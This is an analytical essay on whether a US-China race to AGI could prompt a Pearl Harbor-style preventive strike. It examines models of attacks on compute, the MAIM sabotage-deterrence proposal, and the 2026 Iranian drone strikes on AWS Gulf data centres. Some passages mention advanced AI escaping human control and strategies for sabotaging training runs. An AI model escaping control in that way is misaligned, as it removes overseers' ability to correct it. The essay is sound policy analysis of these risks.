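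An agreement to limit AI would also be hard to verify. Rendall and colleagues ask whether the necessary monitoring is possible, and whether governments would accept it. They are more hopeful about joint safety research, which might succeed even if other proposals fail. Both countries would benefit if whoever built superintelligence first knew how to control it.

The risk that nobody could control advanced AI might also make other forms of cooperation easier. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) presents a set of mathematical models of the race, in which adding dangers that build up over time, such as misuse and loss of control, could create conditions for cooperation. This is because winning a race is worth less, and an agreement to slow down is worth more, if the race might kill everyone.

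If agreement fails, governments might still hold back because they fear sabotage. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), by two of the three scholars behind the October 2026 paper, discusses both this possibility, known as MAIM, and cooperation as ways to avoid a race.

Talks can make an attack less likely even if they never produce a treaty, because a government that expects another meeting in six months has a reason to wait. In 1941 Japan set a deadline for diplomacy and planned to go to war if talks had not succeeded by then. There is no sign that China or the United States has set such a deadline for AI.

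### Why the leader may be more likely to attack

Burdette and Demelash find that a country is more likely to launch a preventive attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from gaining one. The country that is ahead is therefore more likely to attack.

A country with the only AGI in the world would expect to lose much of its advantage when a rival built its own. In the theory of commitment problems, it would be the declining power even though it was still the strongest. It might therefore have a motive for preventive war, which people usually associate with countries that are falling behind.

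A country that already had AGI would also find an attack easier to justify and carry out. It would have seen what AGI could do, and it could use its AGI to plan the attack and defend itself afterwards. A weaker country trying to stop the leader might still wonder whether AGI was as important as people claimed, and it would face a more dangerous opponent.

However, the leader could tighten export controls, protect its secrets better or try to stay ahead instead of attacking. It would also have more to lose from a war that destroyed its own data centres. These are reasons to take seriously the finding that the risk is low in both cases.

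The finding creates a serious problem for the comparison with Pearl Harbor. Japan was under an embargo and had a much smaller economy than its enemy. In the AI race, China faces restrictions on chips, but on present evidence the United States would probably develop AGI first. People who compare chip controls with the oil embargo therefore tend to worry about a Chinese attack, although an American one might be more likely.

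Japan did resemble the leader in an AI race in that its navy was temporarily stronger in the Pacific and its leaders wanted to use that advantage before it disappeared. A country with a monopoly on AGI might reason the same way, but without Japan's desperation. It would not be running out of essential supplies, and if it waited, it would remain the strongest country in the world for at least a while longer.

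### A proposal to bomb Chinese data centres

The clearest public example of such thinking comes from the United States, where Stokes worries that China could overtake the Americans with a surprise breakthrough. If China were close to AGI or had already built it, he writes, the American government should consider extreme measures, including military strikes on the data centres that train and run the system, even as a preventive step.

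Press coverage made this idea more prominent than it is in the report's main recommendations. Stokes recommends an exercise in which officials would work out when and how they might try to halt a Chinese AGI programme. He also wants the United States to talk to China about AI, including AGI. The OECD's *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026) leaves out this context and describes the proposal as widely criticised for being reckless. It is an entry in a database of AI incidents and hazards, and its summary is AI-generated.

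However, Stokes told an online event that agencies including the Defense Department and the National Security Agency should start assessing what intelligence they would need to justify such actions, according to a South China Morning Post article quoted in ludditus's *Quick Luddite Notes*.

Stokes's proposal is hard to reconcile with his doubts about AGI. If a country with AGI might be unable to turn it into power, the United States could reasonably wait to see what China did with it. Bombing another nuclear-armed country makes sense only if waiting would be extremely dangerous. Stokes could answer that governments should study extreme options before they need them, and an exercise might well show that a strike would be a mistake.

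Stokes no longer works for the government, and a think tank report is not American policy. But that may not reassure Chinese officials much, especially if American agencies begin the assessments he recommends. A discussion meant to prepare the United States for being overtaken could make China more afraid of what the United States would do while it was still ahead.

### How a rival could be reassured

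The country in the lead might reduce this fear by showing that it would not use AI to threaten its rivals' survival. Patell and Guest call this strategy restraint and explore how the United States could make it believable. They claim only that it deserves comparison with other ways to prevent a war, not that it is the best one.

They use a simple model to show how much reassurance a rival would need. If the rival attacks, it suffers a loss, c, from the war. If it waits and the United States later dominates it, it suffers a larger loss, V. It should wait as long as the chance of being dominated is no greater than c/V.

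If domination would be five times as bad as the war, for example, the rival should attack only if it sees more than a 20 percent chance of being dominated. If the risk of nuclear escalation made the war nine-tenths as bad as domination, the chance would have to exceed 90 percent. The model assumes that an attack would work. If it might fail, the rival would need to be even more certain of being dominated.

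The rival would not know whether a decisive advantage was possible, whether the United States would gain one or how American leaders would use it. The rival might estimate a 50 percent chance that AI makes such an advantage possible, a 60 percent chance that the United States then gets it, and a 50 percent chance that American leaders use it to dominate others. The overall chance would be 15 percent, so if the rival's threshold for attacking were 20 percent, it should wait. If threatening speeches raised the last estimate to 80 percent, the overall chance would be 24 percent and the rival should attack. American leaders could therefore prevent a war without reassuring the rival completely, but careless threats could cause one.

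Patell and Guest see two main reasons a rival might doubt an American promise. A promise that binds the United States today may mean little once AI has made the country much more powerful. American leaders may also become more aggressive when domination is within reach, or they may be replaced, so even a rival that completely trusted the current president would have to consider the next one.

Spending money to prove good intentions would not solve either problem. A country that secretly planned to dominate its rivals would have even more reason than a peaceful country to avoid an early war, because it would expect larger gains later. It would spend whatever a peaceful country would, so its rivals would learn nothing from the spending.

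A penalty for breaking the promise could work better. If the penalty were at least as large as the gain from domination, even an aggressive country would keep its word, and its rivals would not need to know its intentions. But a large enough penalty is hard to find. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an enemy, and other countries might no longer be able to.

Patell and Guest therefore suggest combining several modest measures:

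- American diplomats could hold regular talks with rivals about how the United States intends to use AI.
- Developers could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that set out how their models should behave.
- Presidents could appoint military and political leaders with records of restraint.
- Congress could require the president to consult it before any first strike, and could get more information about secret weapons programmes.

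Each of these has weaknesses. Developers cannot yet make their models follow such rules reliably, and a rival would find it very hard to confirm that no secret data centre held another model. New oversight of AI weapons might also convince a rival that the United States was about to build some.

They also describe more radical measures. The United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it did not control and use them remotely. The host country could seize or destroy the chips if the United States tried to dominate a rival. The United States could also build weapons that would fire only after an enemy attack, or a switch that would cut the power to important military data centres if it struck first.

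The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran is a partial precedent for automatic punishment. Once a party reported a serious violation, United Nations sanctions would return unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. But restoring sanctions is much easier than restoring a disabled army, and a false alarm could leave a country defenceless. Patell and Guest think it very unlikely that the United States would accept such limits today, and are not sure that it should.

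Placing chips under another country's control would also conflict with Burdette and Demelash's preferred remedy, which is to make data centres dispersed, protected and easy to replace, so that an attacker would gain little by hitting a few of them. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) also favour making the AI industry more resilient, and want the United States to be able to counter a rival's AI weapons. A country confident that it could survive being second would have less reason to attack the leading country.

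In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr proposes combining resilience with mutual restraint and assurance. Resilience could conflict with the other two, because better protected data centres would make an attack less useful but could also make the leader look harder to stop.

Patell and Guest define restraint as a promise not to threaten a rival's survival. Such a promise would do little to reassure a rival that mainly feared an accident with American AI, and it might not rule out a limited attack to stop the rival from building its own AGI. If the leader is more likely to attack than its rivals are, they would also need a promise that it won't launch such an attack.

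## What a strike on compute would achieve

Admiral Yamamoto wanted the raid on Pearl Harbor to keep the American fleet away for about six months while Japan conquered Southeast Asia. Japan did not expect the raid to stop the United States from outbuilding it. An attack on a rival's data centres would probably also gain little but time, so its value would depend on how long the delay lasted and what the attacker could do in that time.

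### What the raid achieved

The raid sank or damaged 21 American ships, including all eight battleships in the harbour. It also destroyed more than 180 aircraft and killed about 2,400 people, while Japan lost 29 of the roughly 350 aircraft it sent. But the harbour was shallow and its repair yard survived almost untouched, so salvage crews could raise most of the sunken ships. Only three ships never returned to service: the battleships Arizona and Oklahoma, and the Utah, an old battleship the navy used for target practice.

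| Battleship | Result of the raid | Back in service |
|---|---|---|
| Arizona | Blew up and sank | Never |
| Oklahoma | Capsized | Never |
| West Virginia | Sank | Mid-1944 |
| California | Sank | Early 1944 |
| Nevada | Ran aground | Late 1942 |
| Pennsylvania, Maryland, Tennessee | Lighter damage | Early 1942 |

The Pacific Fleet's three aircraft carriers were all elsewhere that morning. The attackers left alone the submarine base and the fuel tanks, which held about 4.5 million barrels of oil. Admiral Chester Nimitz, who took command of the fleet at the end of December, later thought that losing this oil would have lengthened the war by two years. American submarines later sank more than half of the merchant shipping that Japan lost, including many of the tankers that carried oil from the Dutch East Indies.

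Yamamoto got his six months. Singapore surrendered in February 1942, the Dutch East Indies in March and the last large American garrison in the Philippines in May. American carriers were raiding Japanese-held islands by 1 February, but their first major victory came in early June at Midway, where they sank four of the six carriers that had attacked Pearl Harbor. The first big American offensive, at Guadalcanal, began in August.

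It is less clear how much of this delay the raid caused. American war plans gave priority to Germany and did not call for the fleet to rescue the Philippines at once. The battleships were also too slow to keep up with the carriers. The fleet might have stayed out of Southeast Asia for months even if Japan had not attacked it.

Sinking the carriers as well would have gained Japan more time, but American shipyards were already building replacements. Record cites the strategist Edward Luttwak, who thought Japan's best option after Pearl Harbor was to ask for peace immediately, offering to give up its ability to hold out for several years in return for whatever terms the Americans would grant. Japan's leaders instead tried to keep everything they had taken, and the time they had gained ran out.

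### A model of attacks on compute

Delaney reviews a forecast by Dan Hendrycks and two co-authors, who expect the threat of sabotage to produce a stalemate they call mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM). The stalemate could last only if attacks could set a rival back a long way or set it back repeatedly.

Nobody has ever tried to stop a country's AI programme by destroying its chips. A quantitative model from 2026 estimates what would happen if the United States or China did this to the other. It starts with a threshold, the amount of "effective compute" that a developer would need to build a certain kind of AI, such as superintelligence. Effective compute depends on both chips and methods. If researchers find a way to train an equally good system with half as much computation, effective compute doubles with the same number of chips.

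The model then combines three inputs: a forecast of how fast the world's compute will grow, data on which countries have it and how they distribute it among sites, and a forecast of how fast methods will improve. A simulated attack removes some of a country's chips, and the model calculates how much later that country reaches the threshold. China's share of the world's compute starts at about 14 percent and falls to 9 percent by the time of the attack, because the model assumes that the United States has further restricted smuggling and rentals.

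The model compares three classes of attack:

| Class | What the attacker destroys | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Either the largest data centres or the chip supply chain | Very little delay from hitting data centres; nearly ten times as much, at its peak, from hitting the supply chain early |
| Medium | Both, once | A peak delay not much longer, but the attack stays useful until later |
| Maximal | Both, and then 90 percent of all new compute every month | Much longer delays |

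The first result is surprising, because it holds even when the attacker destroys 90 percent of a country's compute. The reason is that the country adds more compute each year than the year before. Suppose, for illustration, that a country has 100 units and plans to double its total every year. An attack destroys 90 units, but the country goes on building as planned:

| Time after the attack | Planned compute | Actual compute | Share of plan |
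|---|---|---|---|
| Immediately | 100 | 10 | 10% |
| 1 year | 200 | 110 | 55% |
| 2 years | 400 | 310 | 78% |
| 3 years | 800 | 710 | 89% |

The country never replaces the 90 units, but the loss soon makes little difference. With steady growth, it reaches 400 units only about three and a half months late. An attack that also stopped the supply of new chips would do far more harm, since the country would have only 10 units until the factories reopened.

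The attacked country could also make better use of its remaining chips. In the model, its government can give 90% of all surviving compute, and of any built later, to the leading developer, which then uses all of it for research instead of serving customers. This cancels nearly all of the delay from a medium attack. After an attack on the supply chain alone, the leading developer could end up with more compute than it would have had in peacetime. For example, if China blockaded Taiwan to slow American AI, it might frighten the American government into a much more concentrated effort.

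The model's results suggest that an attack would delay superintelligence by roughly one to five years. If the attack came in the last year before superintelligence, the delay was at most three years in every scenario. A country determined to continue would eventually succeed, so attacks on compute could not maintain a MAIM stalemate indefinitely.

*Against racing to AGI* reaches a similar conclusion without a model. Better methods and better chips do not depend on large clusters in particular places, so sabotage seems unlikely to stop them. If developers learn to train AI across many small sites, they may eventually no longer need big data centres to make progress.

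### The model's weakest assumptions

The model assumes that the country under attack keeps building on schedule. Private investors and insurers would probably hesitate to back new data centres that an enemy might bomb. The government could pay instead, but it would also have a war to fund. If construction stopped for even a year, the delay would be much longer than in the table above.

Pooling the surviving chips would also be harder than in the model, where it happens in the same month as the attack. The chips would belong to competing companies, which use different designs and run services for banks, hospitals and the armed forces. A government might need months to take control of the chips, and would probably not take nine-tenths of them.

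The model includes only damage to chips and factories. A real attack would probably start a wider conflict that also disrupted electricity, trade and the engineers' lives, which is another reason the true delay could be longer.

The forecast of better methods is the most uncertain input. It assumes that AI will speed up AI research so much that a country can quickly make up for lost chips. If that is wrong, an attack might hold a rival back for longer, but the rival would also be much less likely to gain the sudden, overwhelming lead that the attack was meant to prevent.

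All of these delays assume that the attack succeeds. An attacker would have to destroy several dozen sites in a country with nuclear weapons, and the model does not include the probability of success. The exact number of years therefore deserves little weight. The finding that destroying existing chips once would cause only a short delay is more reliable, because it follows from simple arithmetic as long as compute keeps growing fast and the factories survive.

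### Early attacks and late attacks

An attack on the chip supply would cause the longest delay if it came early, when the rival still had to obtain most of the chips it needed. But nobody would yet have seen AI dangerous enough to justify a war. By the time such AI appeared, the rival would already have installed most of those chips, and only an attack on its data centres could slow it quickly.

A government considering a strike on a rival's AI computing power would have to choose between attacking early, based on a guess, and attacking late, with less effect. Japan's leaders did not face this choice because they could count ships and barrels of oil while an attack could still have its greatest effect.

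A short delay could still help a country a lot if it was only slightly behind. If a rival was six months from superintelligence and the attacker was a year away, a one-year delay would let the attacker finish first. This is probably the strongest case for a late attack, and Chinese developers are currently only a few months behind American ones.

However, China would struggle to stay ahead after such an attack. Suppose the United States had 75 percent of the world's compute and China 14 percent, and China destroyed 90 percent of the American total. The United States would be left with 7.5 percent of the pre-attack world total, about half as much as China. But if both countries had been doubling their compute every year and kept to their building plans, the United States would have more than China again in less than two months. China would have little time to turn its lead in chips into a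 lead in AI, even if the United States did not attack Chinese data centres in response.

An American attack on China would instead aim to lengthen a lead the United States already had. The United States would need to hit fewer sites than China would, and its forces are better able to fight far from home. A Chinese attack on the supply chain would also hurt China, which still depends heavily on Nvidia chips. These differences fit Burdette and Demelash's finding that the leading country is the more likely attacker.

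An attack would also make the rival more hostile. The rival would probably move its AI work to secret, protected sites under military control and spend less effort on safety. If it still built superintelligence first, it would have a much stronger reason to use it against the attacker. Pearl Harbor similarly united American opinion against Japan, and in 1943 Roosevelt announced that he would accept only unconditional surrender.

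The attacker might instead use the delay to negotiate, much as Luttwak thought Japan should have done. It could offer to stop if both sides agreed to inspections. A small attack would suit this plan best, because the other government could more easily accept talks afterwards. But judging by the model, a small attack would delay the rival very little, and an attack on dozens of sites would leave few people willing to negotiate.

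### The attacks on Amazon in the Gulf

The United States and Israel attacked Iran at the end of February 2026. Before sunrise on 1 March, Iranian drones hit two data centres in the United Arab Emirates owned by Amazon's cloud business, AWS, according to *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, from the British defence think tank RUSI. Another strike landed near a third AWS data centre, in Bahrain, and damaged it. *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE* suggests that this may have been the first time anyone had targeted data centres in a war.

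Amazon reported structural damage, power failures and water damage from firefighting (Chan, 2026, *Iran’s revenge*). About 60 of its services in the area went down, according to 404 Media's *Amazon Data Centers on Fire After Iranian Missile Strikes on Dubai*. Amazon divides each region into at least three separate zones so that the others can take over if one fails. But the drones disabled two of the three zones in the Emirates at once, and TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* explains that standard backup plans could not handle this.

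Many customers recovered within days by moving to Amazon sites in Europe, Asia or the United States. EnterpriseAM, a business news service that had to move its own website, reported that the ride-hailing company Careem and the food delivery company Talabat were working again while the large bank ADCB's app was still down.

The data centres took far longer to recover. Drone activity disrupted the Bahrain region again later in March, according to Capacity's *AWS Bahrain outage linked to drone activity* (2026). On 30 April Amazon said that neither region could yet support customers' applications, and Tech Newsday's *AWS outage in Middle East to last months after drone strike damage* (2026) predicted several more months of disruption.

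On 15 September Amazon announced that it could not restart several sites in Bahrain and one in the Emirates, according to Arab News' *Amazon says unable to reactivate UAE, Bahrain data centers* (2026). InfoQ's *AWS Cannot Restore Data Held Only in Damaged Middle East Availability Zones* (2026) reports that the damage in Bahrain had spread across several zones and exceeded what Amazon had designed its backup systems to survive. Customers who had kept their data only in the worst-hit zones could not get it back. Haranas' *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (2026) reports that most other customers had resumed work elsewhere and that Amazon was replacing the equipment.

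Iran also claimed later attacks. In April its Revolutionary Guards said they had destroyed Amazon's centre in Bahrain, and in July they claimed to have destroyed it with cruise missiles (Kamiar 2026, *Iran's IRGC claims attack on Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain*). Amazon did not confirm the July attack, and BTW Media's *IRGC claims cruise missiles destroyed AWS Bahrain infrastructure* notes that Amazon's Bahrain region was already out of service.

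*Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026) cites analysts who think these attacks marked a shift to a new kind of war, in which AI has growing strategic importance. *Data centers could help determine who wins the next war* (Ma, 2026) reports that David Deptula, a retired American general, thinks the attacks prove that data centres are an extension of national power. He is probably right that countries at war will now regard data centres as targets.

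The attacks are weak evidence about an AI race, though, because Iran had other motives. The Revolutionary Guards said they had attacked Amazon for supporting the American military. They described the April strike as revenge for the assassination of Iranians, according to China Daily's *Iran says it hit Amazon's cloud computing center in Bahrain* (2026). Iran was already at war with the United States, so it did not have to decide whether slowing a rival's AI was worth starting a war. It also hit sites in small neighbouring countries, whereas a government considering an attack on data centres in Texas would face a much harder decision.

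There is also no sign that the attacks slowed American AI. The American military used Amazon's cloud to run an unclassified version of Anthropic's Claude, but it has not disclosed whether the attacks affected its work. Amazon still planned to spend $220 billion in 2026, mostly on new infrastructure. The Emirates may have lost more than the United States. OpenAI had still not signed a lease for its expected share of a huge data centre complex there, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*, though the war may not be the reason.

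The attacks are better evidence about how hard data centres are to protect and repair. Amazon's guards, fences and cameras could keep out intruders, but a few drones disabled some of its sites for more than six months. An AI developer might also find it harder to recover than a food delivery company did. It would need a very large number of closely connected chips to continue training a leading model, and few companies have that many to spare. Justin Copie, who runs a company that works with Amazon, told Haranas that people do not realise how scarce computing capacity is.

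### Dispersed and protected data centres

Dispersing and protecting data centres, the remedy that Burdette and Demelash prefer, would reduce the gain from an attack.

If a country has ten equal data centres, an attack that destroys five removes half of its compute. If it spreads the same chips evenly over a hundred sites, losing five removes only 5 percent. If stronger buildings and air defences also make half of the strikes fail, five strikes would remove only 2.5 percent on average. The attacker would then need a much larger and more provocative attack to remove half of the country's compute.

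In the earlier model of the decision to attack, this lowers p₁, the chance that an attack prevents the rival from getting ahead. If p₁ falls from 0.3 to 0.1 while the cost of war stays at 0.3, the value of attacking falls from 0 to −0.2. An attack would then make sense only if being overtaken looked even worse.

Developers also regularly save their progress during training, and one that keeps copies in several distant places can lose a building without losing months of work. Amazon's customers learned in the Gulf why the distance matters. The data-centre zones within one of its regions are no more than 100 kilometres apart, which is enough to protect against a fire or a power cut but not against a war.

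Dispersing the chips used in a training run makes training slower and more expensive, because they constantly exchange data. Developers therefore prefer to put as many as possible in one place, close to a large supply of electricity. A company in a close race has little reason to spread them out for the sake of national security unless a government pays or requires it to. Tom's Hardware reports that the Emirates is considering underground sites, which would add to the expense. Protecting data centres would still leave the few factories that make the chips vulnerable.

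Better protection could also make a crisis more dangerous. *Against racing to AGI* warns that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, a rival could threaten them only with missiles. A government that might have settled for secretly damaging a training run would then have to choose between bombing its rival and doing nothing.

A rival might also attack before the new defences were ready, as Japan attacked before the new American fleet was ready. A country would therefore do best to disperse and protect its compute before anyone had a strong reason to attack it.

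## Retaliation and deterrence

American leaders hoped in 1941 that fear of retaliation would hold Japan back. The United States had much greater potential strength, and it moved its fleet and its new long-range bombers closer to Japan as a warning, but Japan attacked both. A government that attacked a rival's data centres today might face nuclear retaliation as well, so deterrence should be much stronger, at least against an open attack.

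### Why deterrence failed in 1941

Until the spring of 1940, most of the American fleet was based in southern California. While it was on manoeuvres near Hawaii, Roosevelt ordered it to stay at Pearl Harbor, hoping to discourage Japan from moving into Southeast Asia. The fleet's commander, Admiral J. O. Richardson, strongly opposed the decision, and Roosevelt replaced him. According to Record, Yamamoto remarked to a colleague that a fleet close enough to strike Japan was also close enough for Japan to attack.

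The American government also sent B-17 bombers to the Philippines, although its planners had long assumed that Japan would quickly capture the islands in a war. Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, and General George Marshall, the army's chief of staff, thought a few dozen bombers would make Japan hesitate. Japanese aircraft destroyed most of the bombers on the ground a few hours after the raid on Pearl Harbor. Edwin Layton, the Pacific Fleet's intelligence officer, later argued that the United States and Britain had made striking first more attractive to Japan by adopting a policy of deterrence before they had the forces to support it.

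Record thinks that if Roosevelt was prepared to fight over Southeast Asia, he should have said so plainly. But Japan's leaders already assumed that the United States would fight, so a warning would mostly have confirmed what they believed. They were wrong to assume that Americans would not keep fighting for long. Roberta Wohlstetter, a historian of the attack, considered this their most unrealistic assumption, given America's reputation for waging war until its enemies surrendered unconditionally.

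In the Perry World House volume, Karl Mueller describes three ways to discourage an attack: making it likely to fail, threatening to punish the attacker, and making peace more attractive. American forces in the Pacific were too weak to make Japan's attack fail, and the United States would need years to inflict the full punishment. The British strategist Basil Liddell Hart thought no government could be expected to accept the American terms for peace. Japan's leaders knew they would probably lose a long war, but judged submission worse.

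### What nuclear weapons change

Japan could hope for a limited war because the United States needed two or three years to turn its factories' output into overwhelming forces, and Japan's leaders thought Americans might give up before then. China and the United States could now destroy each other's cities with nuclear weapons within an hour, so neither could plan to win a large war by waiting for the other to give up. Mueller expects major wars between great powers to remain the easiest kind to deter, because the harm they would do is so obvious.

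Smaller attacks are harder to deter because a threat of nuclear retaliation is not believable below some level of damage, and nobody can know exactly where that level is in advance. An attacker might therefore hope, as Japan did, that its victim would accept the loss rather than fight on.

Threatening to respond in kind might not deter an attack either. Mueller compares this to chess, where a player may gladly give up a rook to take the opponent's queen. If China had 14 percent of the world's compute and the United States had 75 percent, an exchange that destroyed all of it would make the United States lose over five times as much as China, along with its lead for a while. To deter such an attack, the United States would have to threaten something besides Chinese data centres, and more drastic threats would be less believable.

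Mueller also finds it plausible that Chinese leaders facing a decisive defeat in the AI race would feel as desperate as Japan's did. But if Fearon is right about nuclear deterrence, China could let its rival pull ahead and still refuse to submit. Japan lacked that option because the embargo was already depleting the fuel it would need to resist.

### Mutual assured AI malfunction

In March 2025, Dan Hendrycks, former Google head Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, the founder of the AI data company Scale AI, proposed using the threat of attack to prevent a race. They expect that if a state tried to build superintelligence alone, its rivals would sabotage the project before it was finished, because the system would endanger them whether the state kept control of it or lost it. If every government expected this, none would try to win the race outright. They call this condition mutual assured AI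 malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

Others had already suggested using force against AI development. *Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), notes that MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky called in 2023 for an international halt to the most advanced AI work. He wanted participating countries to be willing to bomb a data centre that broke the rules. MAIM, by contrast, could begin without a treaty, because governments can already spy on and sabotage each other.

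Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang arrange the possible actions as a ladder, from the least to the most provocative:

1. Spies watch the rival's AI projects.
2. Covert sabotage disrupts the training of a dangerous system.
3. Open cyberattacks disable data centres.
4. Physical attacks destroy data centres or their power supplies.
5. Wider hostilities threaten things that have nothing to do with AI.

Starting with less severe actions gives the rival a chance to back down. To make deterrence more stable, *Superintelligence Strategy* recommends that governments discuss which projects they would find intolerable, build data centres far from cities, and agree on inspections. It also advises against protecting AI projects in ways that a rival could see as a drastic escalation.

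Nuclear deterrence relies on the threat of retaliation after an attack, whereas MAIM depends on acting first. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, compare it to American efforts to stop Iran from developing nuclear weapons. They call acting first preemption, though in the ordinary sense it would be preventive. As Mueller points out, preemptive war may be legal, while preventive war usually is not. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a bid for total dominance could itself count as an act of war, which would make sabotage a form of self-defence.

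Delaney breaks the forecast into three claims and estimates how likely each is if the ones before it hold. He sees a 70 percent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone built superintelligence. He gives a 60 percent chance that China would then take action that delayed American AI by at least six months, and a 60 percent chance that the United States would then back down. Multiplying the three gives about a 25 percent chance that all of them hold.

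These rough judgments by one researcher imply a 42 percent chance that China would act and a 17 percent chance that it would act without the United States backing down. Even someone who takes the logic of MAIM seriously can therefore think that sabotage, once begun, would fail to produce a settlement about two times in five.

### How MAIM differs from nuclear deterrence

Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, list seven features that made nuclear deterrence effective. They think four are missing from MAIM and the other three are in doubt:

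| Nuclear deterrence | MAIM |
|---|---|
| A nuclear launch is an unmistakable trigger | Missing: AI improves step by step |
| Each side can see an attack coming | Missing: a rival can hide its progress |
| The victim knows who attacked | Missing: attackers can disguise their work |
| The victim can still hit back afterwards | In doubt |
| The response almost certainly succeeds | In doubt: a developer can rebuild or move |
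| The weapons stay under control | In doubt: advanced AI might escape control |
| Both sides understand all this | Missing: few officials know the theory |

Hendrycks and Khoja object that critics are judging MAIM by the wrong standard, because a state does not need to survive an attack and hit back if it plans to stop the dangerous project first. They also argue that the risk of sabotage can discourage a developer even if nobody could prove who was responsible. This is a good answer to the third and fourth rows of the table, but it makes the first two more important, because a government that intends to act before any attack has to know when to act.

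### Knowing when to act

Hendrycks has suggested drawing the line at an "intelligence recursion", in which thousands of AI systems do AI research without human help. MIRI considers this almost the last possible moment to respond. A country could be very close to the line while using the same systems for ordinary programming, then cross it quickly. It could also approach so gradually that no single step seemed to justify an attack. The line is already hard to place because AI does some AI research under human direction.

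Hendrycks and Khoja think a recursion would probably take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to act. They also think a red line can be useful without being precise. American generals have said that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested exactly how destructive it would have to be. Delaney gives the example of Russian aircraft near NATO countries. Russia does not know what would make NATO shoot one down, but it would probably be bolder if it knew that NATO never would.

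These examples show that a vague red line can deter people from doing something unusual. But AI developers train better models every year, and each improvement earns them money. A vague threat seems much less likely to stop an activity that the other side considers normal and profitable.

MIRI would draw the line much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres. Governments could monitor these more easily than a model's abilities, but drawing the line there would mean giving up some of AI's benefits. A country would also be threatening force over technology not yet shown to be dangerous, and its rival would have good reason to doubt the threat.

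Spies might also misread what they saw. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold imagines American officials noticing that China is stockpiling chips and concluding that it is surging ahead, when it is preparing a national cloud service. Or they might miss a new method that needed few chips. DeepSeek's R1 model surprised senior American officials in January 2025, although they had been watching Chinese AI for years. China also has at least a dozen American developers to follow. And a government that feared sabotage might spread false reports that its work was going badly.

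Inspections would help, and Hendrycks and his co-authors hope the threat of sabotage would persuade governments to accept them. MIRI finds this circular, because a government would need inspections to know when to carry out its threat, but would need a believable threat to get the inspections.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor information would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. That is true, but a mistaken report does more harm if a government has promised to act on such reports. If it had made no such promise, officials who doubted the evidence could wait without looking weak.

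### Whether a rival would believe the threat

Iskander Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr argued in 2025 that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without nuclear weapons. The earlier model of attacks on compute required hitting only several dozen sites, but even that would be an enormous assault on a nuclear power. Wildeford and Delaney suggest that China's leaders might prefer to risk American domination rather than nuclear war. The 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack, so even the lower steps of the escalation ladder carry some risk.

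Cyberattacks would be easier to threaten, but they might not achieve enough. MIRI cites Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iranian uranium enrichment equipment. It was one of the most successful cyberattacks in history, but it probably affected only about 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have reached. If a cyberattack damages a model, developers can also return to a saved version. In simulated AI races that MIRI's David Abecassis had watched, the two sides often sabotaged each other, and both continued to make progress, but more slowly.

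Rehman and his colleagues raise a more basic problem, which Hendrycks and Khoja quote. A state loses its superintelligence project whether it gives the project up or a rival sabotages it, so it risks only wasted money by trying.

A simple calculation shows what else the threat would need. Suppose success is worth G to the state, and rivals have a chance r of stopping the project. If they stop it, they also do the state some extra harm, H. The state should give up only if

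rH > (1 − r)G

If G is 10 and rivals have an 80 percent chance of stopping the project, H must be more than 2.5. If their chance is only 50 percent, H must be more than 10. Therefore, when sabotage is unreliable, the threat must include punishment well beyond the project. This is why MIRI expects MAIM to drift from disabling dangerous projects towards threatening the rest of the country, which is far more likely to lead to war.

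In reply, Hendrycks and Khoja claim less for MAIM than its name suggests. They argue that even a state determined to build superintelligence might choose safer methods if its rivals singled out the riskiest methods for sabotage. The state would also have to spend money protecting its projects, which would slow it down and reveal its intentions. These benefits seem realistic, but the race would continue, more slowly and with more hostility.

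### Pressure to strike early, hide or rush

Nuclear deterrence became fairly stable once each side could retaliate after a first strike, because neither gained much by attacking first. Mazarr objects that MAIM reverses this by requiring both sides to be constantly ready to attack. He and his colleagues expected each government to study the other's AI work "with an intensity verging on paranoia" and warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

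Fear of sabotage could also lead a government to sabotage its rival. In the AI Frontiers article, Arnold describes a government that thinks its rival sees it as close to superintelligence. The government therefore expects an attack and considers attacking first, and the rival can reason the same way. An attack made for this reason would be truly preemptive.

This spiral is less compelling if each side can retaliate without its data centres. A country whose AI project was threatened would still have its missiles and submarines, so losing the first exchange would not leave it helpless. The danger would increase if armed forces came to rely on the compute that a rival wanted to destroy.

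A developer might also try to reach superintelligence before anyone could stop it. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr point out that whoever got there first might be able to block the other side's attack. The threat of attack would then deter cautious developers more than those who moved fastest.

A government could also respond by hiding its work underground or spreading it across many sites, which would make its rivals more anxious. MAIM's supporters therefore want developers to stay exposed. Delaney lists policies that would suit this aim, including remote data centres and stopping short of the highest level of cybersecurity, so that rivals could see what was happening and interfere without missiles.

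A government seems unlikely to accept this. Weak security would let in thieves as well as saboteurs, and the companies that own the data centres would object. Building far from cities could also make an attack more tempting. Mueller notes that placing a target near civilians can strengthen deterrence, because an attacker would expect a harsher response. Placing it there would also make an attack much worse if deterrence failed.

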